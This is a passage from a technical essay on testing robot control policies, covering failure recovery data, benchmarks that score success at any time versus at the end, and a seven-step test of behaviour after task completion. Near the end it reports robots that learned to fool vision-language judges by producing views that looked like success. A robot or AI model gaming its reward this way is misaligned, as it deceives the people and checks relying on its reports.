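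Li and colleagues also compared how often each policy recovered from its own failures with how often other policies recovered from the same failures. On RoboTwin, policies recovered from their own natural failures only 15% to 20% of the time, while the best other policy for each set of failures succeeded 58% to 70% of the time. The comparison is biased against the original policy, because the annotators chose points from which it had not recovered. Still, the results show that most of these states were recoverable, and that a second attempt by the same policy often fails for the same reason as the first.

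### Help from outside the policy

On LIBERO, Li and colleagues tried two ways of helping π0.5 recover. The first started it 30 steps before the recovery point, which raised success from 64.4% to 74.0%. The simulator reached this earlier state by replaying fewer actions, so the objects were also in their earlier positions, which moving the arm back can't guarantee. The second kept the original starting state but gave control for 30 steps to a correction policy trained on other policies' successful recoveries. π0.5 then took over again, and success reached 71.2%.

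Both methods did better when a learned monitor decided when to intervene, at 77.0% and 75.5%. But this monitor might well trigger an intervention after the task is complete, such as when a cup is already on its shelf. Its training data labels every frame from the recovery point onwards as a reason to intervene, even when the policy recovered and completed the task, so most nearly finished scenes have that label.

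### Recovery data before robot arms

If policies can't recover because their demonstrations contain no failures, the obvious remedy is to add failures. Researchers tried this with self-driving vehicles more than 30 years ago, using ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a van by imitating its driver. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1991) pointed out that a driver who stays in the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there.

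Pomerleau created examples of a misplaced van by using software to shift each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 cm, and correct the steering direction for each new view. Each image from a well-placed van gave 14 such examples, so nobody had to drive badly to collect them. DAgger later got such examples from the learner's own runs.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, applied the older idea to whole trajectories. Their roughly 60 days of expert driving contained almost no recoveries. As Waymo's *Learning to Drive* explains, nobody wants expert drivers to climb curbs or nearly crash to demonstrate a recovery. The researchers instead took recorded trajectories, shifted the car near the middle of each trajectory by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original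 endpoint. They gave these examples a tenth of the normal weight in training so that the network would not learn to swerve.

Bansal and colleagues tested recovery in 20 simulated scenarios in which the car approached a bend off-centre and at an angle. The car never recovered when trained by pure imitation. With the altered trajectories added to its training, it recovered in the 10 scenarios with lower starting speeds. Adding penalties for collisions and for leaving the road made no further difference until the researchers also reduced the influence of imitation relative to these penalties. The car then recovered in all 20.

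Both methods return the vehicle to a path that continues. Pomerleau planned to have a separate module with a map handle stopping at a destination. Bansal and colleagues removed recordings in which the car stood still for a long time, so their data would have contained few examples of a car staying parked after arrival.

### Human recoveries for real robots

A robot arm's camera images are harder to alter convincingly, because a dropped object changes the scene in ways that shifting an image can't reproduce. So someone usually has to set up the failure and record the correction. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, posted July 2026) made this faster by having people record recoveries with their own hands while wearing cameras on the head and wrists. A person recorded about 517 usable recoveries per hour this way, compared with 49 when operating the robot.

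A human hand moves differently from a gripper, so the method doesn't copy the hand's path. From each human recovery, it computes four numbers that describe how much corrective movement remains over a short period, but not its direction. The robot learns the direction and the actual movements from a smaller set of robot recoveries. Another output estimates how much the current scene calls for recovery, and the higher the estimate, the more the four numbers influence the robot's actions.

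The experiments covered four tasks on real robots: inserting a brush into a tube, sweeping rubbish into a dustpan and emptying it, fitting a disk into a groove, and stacking two cubes. Each percentage in the table comes from 80 runs, 20 per task. The amounts of data are per task.

| Training data | Normal start (%) | Failed start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| 50 robot successes, 300 human recoveries | 42.5 | 8.8 |
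| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries | 56.3 | 52.5 |
| The same robot data, 300 human successes | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| The same robot data, 300 human recoveries, simply mixed in | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| The same robot data, 300 human recoveries, EgoRecovery | 80.0 | 85.0 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that a policy can sometimes complete a task and still be unable to recover from failure. That policy completed over a third of its runs from normal starts but none from failed ones, although the failed starts were no further from the goal. In the brush task, for example, the robot already held the brush and the tube after a failed insertion. This may be why the best policy did slightly better from failed starts than from normal ones.

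The last two rows use the same data, so the 14-point difference in recovery comes from how the policy learned from it. Recognising when to recover also mattered, as success from normal starts fell from 80% to 70% when the recovery signal influenced every action. Human recordings could not entirely replace robot recoveries. With only 20 robot recoveries per task, success from failed starts was 75% even with 600 human ones.

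Ge and colleagues tested the same kinds of failure they had trained on, though in different configurations. Recovery data helped far less in *LIBERO-Recover*, where the failures were more varied. Liu and colleagues added 3,184 recovery demonstrations, which made up about 40% of all training frames. GR00T's success rate from failed states rose only from 17.8% to 21.2%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 23.0% to 25.4%. From normal starts, GR00T's success rate rose by 0.7 points and OpenVLA-OFT's fell by 0.5.

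Liu and colleagues conclude that recovery training does not transfer to errors that arise in ordinary runs. OpenVLA-OFT is weak evidence for this because it could have gained less than three points. GR00T could have gained 13.5 points, so its small gain is stronger evidence. A policy that recovers well when placed in a failed state may still not detect that its own run has gone wrong.

They also report gains from giving policies earlier images for comparison, but those policies appear to have trained on the recovery data as well. Compared with policies that had only the recovery data, adding the earlier images raised OpenVLA-OFT's success from failed states by 1.4 points and lowered GR00T's by 2.3, so it is unclear whether the images helped.

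### Starting states that would test a finished task

None of these experiments measures whether a robot returns after completing its task. *LIBERO-Recover* defines a failed state as one in which the goal condition is false, which excludes every finished task. *RoboRecover* also starts from unfinished tasks, and it ends each run as soon as the robot succeeds. If the runs that supplied its starting states also stopped on success, they could not have captured a robot finishing its task and then undoing it.

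*EgoRecovery* comes closest to testing what robots do after they complete a task. It requires success to last three seconds, so a cube that topples straight away doesn't count. However, Ge and colleagues don't report how many runs reached the goal and then lost it, and three seconds is too short to reveal slow drift or a robot repeating the task.

A test of recovery after completion would need different starting states. For the cup robot, they could include these:

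| Starting state | Good response | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Cup on the shelf, fingers still around it | Let go and withdraw | An unfinished release |
| Cup on the shelf, arm idle for a minute | Stay still | Drift, repetition or undoing |
| Cup on the shelf, arm pushed far to one side | Stay clear or return without touching the cup | Redoing the task because the arm is out of place |
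| Cup on the shelf, arm where a recovery controller hands back | Stay still | A return loop like the hypothetical car's |
| Cup knocked off the shelf after completion | Put it back and stop | Failure to restore a lost success |
| Cup just short of the shelf | Complete the placement | Stopping whenever the task looks nearly done |

The goal condition is already true in the first four states, so every policy would get full marks on them before moving if success at any time counted. The last state checks for policies that freeze, since an arm that never moved would pass three of the first four.

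For the knocked-off cup, it would help to include a matching run in which the cup fell before reaching the shelf. If the two scenes are identical, a policy without memory should do equally well in both. If a policy with memory does better in one than the other, having completed the task once affects its recovery. Li and colleagues reset the policy's memory at the recovery point, so this comparison would also require giving the policy the earlier observations. Otherwise, it would have no record of having finished. This matters most for policies that rely on a long history, like the block-sorting robot's.

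Such states could also supply training data. Suppose someone starts the hypothetical car at 11, one unit past its destination, and drives it back to 10. This adds the pair (11, −1) to the original ten. A policy that interpolates between +1 at position 9 and −1 at position 11 would output zero at 10 and stay there. The straight-line policy is harder to correct. With two copies of the new pair, least squares fits a line that stops the car at about 10.3, much closer to the destination than if two waiting steps there had been added instead. With three copies, the car stops at about 9.2, short of its destination.

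## Testing a controller past the end of its training episodes

Many robot benchmarks can't show what a policy does after success. Some end the run as soon as the goal condition is true. Others let it continue, but researchers report a score that doesn't depend on what happens after success.

### Reaching a goal and keeping it

The TriFinger robot has three arms with three joints each and moves a cube around inside a bowl-shaped arena. Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, used it to test policies learned from recordings. In the Push task, the robot has 15 seconds to get the cube within 2 cm of a target position. In the Lift task, it has 30 seconds to raise the cube to a target in the air and turn it to within 22 degrees of a target orientation. Every run lasts the full time, and the benchmark defines three measures:

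- *Momentary success* means that the goal condition holds at one particular step.
- *Transient success* means that it holds at one step or more, which is the same as success at any time.
- Plain *success* means that it holds at the last step.

Gürtler and colleagues use the last of these as their main score because a cube can pass through the target by accident, but keeping it there is much harder. The table compares two of the measures for recordings from the real robots. The "expert" policies were trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The last column is calculated from the other two.

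| Recordings | Success at any time (%) | Success at the end (%) | Successes lost by the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, expert | 98 | 92 | 6 |
| Push, half expert and half weaker policy | 72 | 51 | 29 |
| Lift, expert | 87 | 67 | 23 |
| Lift, expert with smoothed movements | 82 | 64 | 22 |
| Lift, half expert and half weaker policy | 66 | 40 | 39 |

They then trained new policies on the expert recordings, by behaviour cloning and by four methods of offline reinforcement learning, which use recorded rewards but no further practice. These are the rates of success at the end on the real robots:

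| Method | Push (%) | Lift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 74 | 27 |
| Critic regularised regression (CRR) | 87 | 57 |
| Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) | 80 | 24 |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | 75 | 29 |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 54 | 0 |

The published tables give transient success for the recordings but not for these policies, so they don't show whether a cloned policy that scores 27% on lifting rarely gets the cube to the target or often gets it there and then drops it. These two problems would need different remedies.

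A lack of training data explains many of the earlier cases, but it can't explain the losses in the recordings. The experts earned reward at every step for keeping the cube near its target, and the recordings continue to the time limit, so they contain plenty of holding. The experts lost the cube mainly because holding it is physically difficult. Vibrating fingers and noisy estimates of the cube's position loosen the grip. Smoothing the movements reduced the number of drops, especially late in a run, though it didn't raise the success rate at the end. A success that doesn't last therefore doesn't prove that there was a gap in training, though it is a reason to look for one.

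Even this benchmark limits the time after completion. Earlier work on the same robot measured success after 60 seconds, but Gürtler and colleagues chose 30, partly to avoid runs in which the robot mostly holds the cube in place. Shorter runs suit collecting data on lifting, but they give the robot less time to drop the cube after lifting it.

### What benchmarks count as success

Metaworld is a widely used set of simulated tasks. Its *Evaluation* page counts a run as successful if the goal condition holds at any step, and the example code there stops the run at that step and moves on to the next task.

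ManiSkill, another simulator, takes the opposite approach. Its *Setup* page tells researchers to keep runs going after success or failure, and its code records whether each occurred at any time and whether it held at the end. But the page also advises that, for learning from demonstrations, "the only metric that matters" is generally success at any time, and adds that most research with ManiSkill reports this measure. Researchers who follow this advice leave out success at the end, even though the simulator records it.

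The choice of score can reverse a comparison. In *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GTP-FA, a method that chooses a grasp, estimates whether each failure came from the grasp or the later movement, and directs further training accordingly. They applied it to several learning methods, including PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and reported both scores on eight ManiSkill tasks. On four of them, plain PPO did better than PPO with GTP-FA by one score and much worse by the other.

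| Task | PPO, any time (%) | GTP-FA, any time (%) | PPO, at the end (%) | GTP-FA, at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a peg upright | 99.3 | 96.3 | 25.0 | 48.7 |
| Pick up a cube | 99.2 | 91.2 | 41.6 | 80.4 |
| Push a cube | 100 | 98.1 | 51.0 | 68.3 |
| Pull a cube | 99.3 | 96.1 | 41.2 | 71.7 |

Plain PPO stood the peg upright in nearly every run but lost about three quarters of those successes by the end. A researcher who followed ManiSkill's advice would have concluded that GTP-FA made the policy slightly worse on all four tasks. Across all eight tasks, GTP-FA raised the success rate by an average of 9.0 percentage points when success at any time counted, and by 31.5 points when only success at the end counted.

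These scores don't show why PPO lost its successes. If its training episodes ended on success, it had no practice at staying at the goal, but the goals may also be hard to hold. The results may also contain copying errors, since three partial versions of the PPO method have identical figures for picking and pulling.

### A hold requirement that never ran

A test can also accidentally leave out what happens after the agent reaches its goal. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* required agents to hold the goal state for 300 steps (15 seconds), but runs ended as soon as they met the goal, so the requirement wasn't applied to any of the reported successes. One run counted as a success while a block was still falling by about 8 cm per step.

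The same project also shows how a test can be too strict. Before using its policies, the system ran each one from 12 demonstrated starting states for one and a half times the length of the demonstration, and checked only the final state. One policy had to turn a peg so that another policy could insert it. In all 12 runs, it first got the peg into position between steps 347 and 384, but lost that position before the check at step 570, so it scored 0 out of 12.

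A written report based on these scores advised the agent against routine use of this policy. The agent then began with a different one in all eight test layouts and completed the task in only one of them. A version of the system without the scores completed all eight. (That version also had one policy fewer for each skill, so the scores may not explain the whole difference.)

The right score depends on what happens after the policy reaches its goal. Reaching it briefly is enough if another policy takes over immediately, but no other policy takes over at the last stage of a task, so the result has to last.

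### Step 1: keep the policy running

The test below draws on the precautions taken in these experiments and the problems described in earlier sections. First, nothing in the simulator, a wrapper around it or the code that calls the policy can end the run at success. The tester should confirm this with a policy known to fail, such as one that carries the cup across the shelf without letting go. That policy should reach the goal position and then fail the test. This check would have exposed the missing 300-step hold on the first run.

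Each run should continue for a fixed time after the policy completes the task, instead of stopping at a fixed total number of steps. With a limit of 200 steps, a policy that succeeds at step 50 has 150 steps left in which it could undo its work, while one that succeeds at step 190 has only 10. Measuring success at the final step can therefore make a slow policy look more stable than a fast one. The policy should also keep its memory after it completes the task, because resetting the memory would create a situation that never occurs in use.

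How long to continue the test depends on what the tester wants to see. The block-sorting robot broke its finished order within half a minute but took almost three minutes to restore it, so continuing for only one minute would have shown the robot breaking the order but not the full cycle.

### Step 2: make the goal hold for a stated time

Requiring success to last for a short time excludes accidents such as the falling block. The drawer and door tasks in *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* required success for three consecutive steps at 80 steps per second, which is less than 0.04 seconds. That would reject a flicker in the measurements, but not a door that swings shut again.

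Even a requirement of a few seconds says little about the next minute. Suppose a policy has a constant probability q of losing the goal at each step. The probability that the goal survives k steps is then

(1 − q)ᵏ.

If a policy has a q = 0.001 chance of losing the goal at each step and takes 20 steps per second, 94% of successes last three seconds but only 30% last a minute. With real policies, this chance varies over time. One may be most likely to knock the cup over while it withdraws its hand, and another may drift for five minutes before its elbow reaches the shelf. The tester should record the time of the first loss in each run and report the share of successes that still hold after several intervals, such as one second, ten seconds and one minute.

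### Step 3: start some runs just past the goal

Studying what a policy does after it finishes its task is slow if every run has to complete the task first, especially if the policy often fails. Runs can instead start from finished scenes like those listed for the cup robot. It also helps to vary how far past the goal they start. Starting the hypothetical car at 10, 11, 12 and 15, for example, would immediately show that it outputs the same movement everywhere.

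Starting a run at the goal can mislead the tester in two ways. A policy with memory also needs the observations that led there, as in the test with the knocked-off cup. A policy that plans in chunks may behave differently because it normally reaches the goal with planned movements left, but plans afresh when it starts there. The tester should let some runs reach the goal normally and check that they continue much as the artificially started ones do.

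### Step 4: disturb the finished scene

Some disturbances leave the goal condition true, such as pushing the resting arm aside, switching on a lamp or putting a second cup on the table. The best response is to do almost nothing, so a policy that treats any unfamiliar view as the start of the task will fail. Testers should increase the size of the disturbance from run to run, so that they can report how much the controller tolerates ("stays clear of the cup after pushes of up to 20 cm") as well as whether it passed.

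Other disturbances make the goal condition false, and the tester has to decide in advance what the robot should do about them. Putting the cup back is helpful if it slid off the shelf, but a nuisance or worse if a person took it down to drink from it. The goal condition is false in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine which response is correct.

A push test needs undisturbed runs of the same length for comparison, because an arm that ends up somewhere else after a push might have drifted there anyway.

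### Step 5: switch recovery on and off

If the robot has a recovery controller, the test should run each starting state and disturbance twice, once with the controller and once without. Pairs in which both versions keep the goal, or both lose it, don't show which is better. The remaining pairs are repairs, in which only the version with recovery keeps the goal, and disruptions, in which only the version without it does. These two groups determined whether Backtrack's retreats were worthwhile.

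If recovery made no difference, each of these differing pairs would be equally likely to be a repair or a disruption. Six repairs and no disruptions would then be fairly surprising, because a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, has a probability of about 3%. With six repairs and one disruption, the probability rises to 12.5%, so even a split that looks convincing may not be enough to show that recovery made a difference. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* compared versions of its system in this way on 16 new tasks and obtained both of these splits.

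### Step 6: count returns, re-completions and damage separately

A single success rate can't describe a run in which the robot finishes its task, takes the cup down, breaks a plate and puts the cup back. The following counts would distinguish that run from one in which the robot stopped after finishing.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Loss | The goal condition changes from true to false |
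| Return | The robot comes back to a familiar state, whether or not the goal condition holds there |
| Re-completion | The goal condition becomes true again after a loss |
| Damage | Something falls, breaks or moves that should have stayed in place |
| Time at the goal | The share of steps after first completion at which the condition is true |

In the 100 steps after it first arrives, the hypothetical car with its recovery route leaves the goal 25 times, and each time it returns and completes the task again. A tester who counted only how often the car completed the task again after leaving would score it at 100%, even though it spent 25% of those steps at the goal.

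Damage must be defined so that a program can detect it. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a drop when a held object is more than 10 cm below its height at the start of the measurement and touches neither the gripper nor the goal for two steps in a row. It also counts other objects that fall more than 10 cm.

By this definition, a policy that put groceries into a basket in every run also had a physical incident in 31% of its runs. All of these runs ended with the item touching the basket, so the robot may often have dropped the right item into the right place from too high. Such a drop hardly matters for a packet of cream cheese, but it would matter for a box of eggs. Someone should watch a few of the flagged runs before concluding that they involved damage.

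### Step 7: run enough trials

Suppose the true probability of a failure after completion is p. If runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 48 | 6% |
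| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A controller that spoils one task in seven could therefore still produce twenty clean runs, which would be a respectable demonstration on a real robot. The rows for 36 and 48 match the numbers of trials Gürtler and colleagues gave each trained policy on Lift and Push. If one run fails, the tester needs about 473 runs instead of 300 to keep the bound at 1%.

Only runs that reach completion count towards these totals. A policy that completes its task in a quarter of attempts would need about 1,200 attempts to supply 300 finished tasks, which is another reason to start some runs past the goal. The runs also have to differ, because 300 repetitions from one starting position provide little evidence about how the policy behaves from others.

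The bound applies to one trained network, not to the method that produced it. Performance on the real TriFinger robots varied so much between training runs that Gürtler and colleagues tested 20 versions of the expert and kept the best. A team that plans to retrain its policy should test several versions.

These numbers are feasible for some real robots. The TriFinger robots recorded 2,400 lifting runs in 20 hours of robot time because they reset their own scenes and the arena's walls keep the cube inside. A robot that somebody has to reset by hand would take much longer, and if the task can break things, most of the runs would have to be in simulation.

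### Testing the stop itself

A robot that stops when its task is complete must also stop well, and a test from the usual starting position may not show whether it can. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the vision-language-action model OpenVLA-OFT to refuse one task while still performing the other nine in the same LIBERO suite. In their test, the original policy began the forbidden task and a retrained version took over partway through. The early takeover came ten steps after the gripper was first commanded to close, and the later one came halfway between that point and completion.

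The table shows averages over three suites. GradDiff trains the policy to move away from the demonstrated actions on the forbidden task, and NPO-RT is a gentler method with the same purpose. Refusal training teaches the arm to return to its home position. SAFI is Liu and colleagues' own method.

| Policy | Completes the forbidden task from the start (%) | Completes it after takeover (%) | Physical incidents after takeover (%) |
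|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.1 | 99.7 | 12.1 |
| NPO-RT | 1.5 | 31.9 | 19.9 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 11.7 | 27.5 |
| Refusal training | 0.2 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| SAFI | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The problem is clearer in individual tasks. After refusal training, the robot never turned on a stove when it started from the beginning, but when it took over partway, it turned the stove on in 97.5% of early takeovers and all later ones. When it took over late with a wine bottle already in its grip, it never completed the forbidden placement, but 65% of those runs included a drop or a fall. A test that checked only for completion would have counted all of those runs as safe refusals.

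SAFI trains the policy on recordings of the forbidden task, but replaces the original actions with ones that hold the arm in place and let the gripper keep doing what it was doing. The policy trains at the same time on unchanged demonstrations of the other tasks. Without these demonstrations, it lost the ability to do any of those tasks.

These examples had to include the states in which the policy would later need to stop. When all of them came from before the gripper first closed, the policy still refused the task from the start, but after a takeover it completed the task in 100% of runs on one suite and 98.7% on another. When the same number of examples came from the whole length of the recordings, both rates fell to 0.6%.

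This fits the case of the VLA that kept moving despite its 100 recordings of stillness. A robot that has learned to stop halfway through a task may also fail to stay still when the task is already finished, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this. They also removed one task permanently and didn't test a spoken command to stop. All their results come from simulation, with one training run per policy.

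SAFI wasn't perfect either. With one bowl, it completed the forbidden task after 27.5% of late takeovers.

A simpler check, made before any training, would suit almost any robot. From each takeover state, a script commanded the arm to hold still, and only tasks in which this prevented both completion and physical incidents were kept. The equivalent after completion is to command no movement as soon as the goal condition is true and see whether the condition lasts. If it doesn't, the problem is in the stop rather than the policy.

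Held objects still moved, by an average of 0.6 to 2.4 cm under the scripted hold and 1.5 to 4.8 cm under SAFI. With a tolerance of 2 cm, as in the TriFinger tasks, some of these holds would have failed to keep the object at the goal.

### When an external stop is enough

An engineer might object that most of this testing is unnecessary if a separate program detects completion and stops the robot, because what the policy would have done next no longer matters. Ge and colleagues' work with a cube-stacking arm supports this view, since more of its stacks stayed intact when commands stopped at the predicted end of the task.

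The objection is right when two conditions hold: the detector reliably recognises completion, and the robot has a safe resting state. Let d be the share of finished tasks in which the detector stops the robot in time, h the share of those stops that spoil the result, and s the share of unstopped tasks that the policy goes on to spoil. The share of finished tasks lost is then

d·h + (1 − d)·s.

If d = 0.99 and stopping does no harm, the total loss is at most 1%, even if the policy spoils every task that the detector misses. That may well be good enough for a cup on a shelf with the arm already withdrawn. But if d = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the loss is 5%, and the engineer can't know this without measuring s by letting the policy keep running. Even a reliable detector needs trials, because it has to catch about 300 completions in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1%.

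The formula leaves out false alarms, which stop the robot before it has finished. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) used vision-language models to judge robots' progress on their tasks. They reviewed 100 runs by hand and sorted the judges' errors by cause. Hallucinated success was the main cause of 42% of the errors with GPT-5 and 38% with Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 9% for a model they had trained for the purpose. These are shares of errors, not error rates, and newer models may well do better.

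The robots also learned from rewards supplied by the judges. When the judges were general-purpose models, many robots learned to produce views that looked like success while achieving almost nothing. A completion detector used as a policy's reward is therefore a poor choice for deciding when to stop that policy, because the policy may have learned to fool it.

The second condition fails whenever the finished state needs continued effort. Success in TriFinger's Lift task means holding a cube in the air with three fingers, and cutting the motors would drop it. The policy, or some other controller, must keep adjusting the grip, so its behaviour after completion is part of the task. A drone above its target and a car on a slope have the same problem. Liu and colleagues accept that holding still is the wrong response when an object is unstable or the robot is in the middle of a physical interaction.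 The robot may first need to put something down or withdraw from contact, and that movement needs its own test.

An external stop also lasts only until the robot gets its next instruction. If a household robot has put away a cup and receives a new instruction an hour later, its policy starts with the cup on the shelf and the arm wherever the stop left it. The demonstrations for the new task may never have started from that state.
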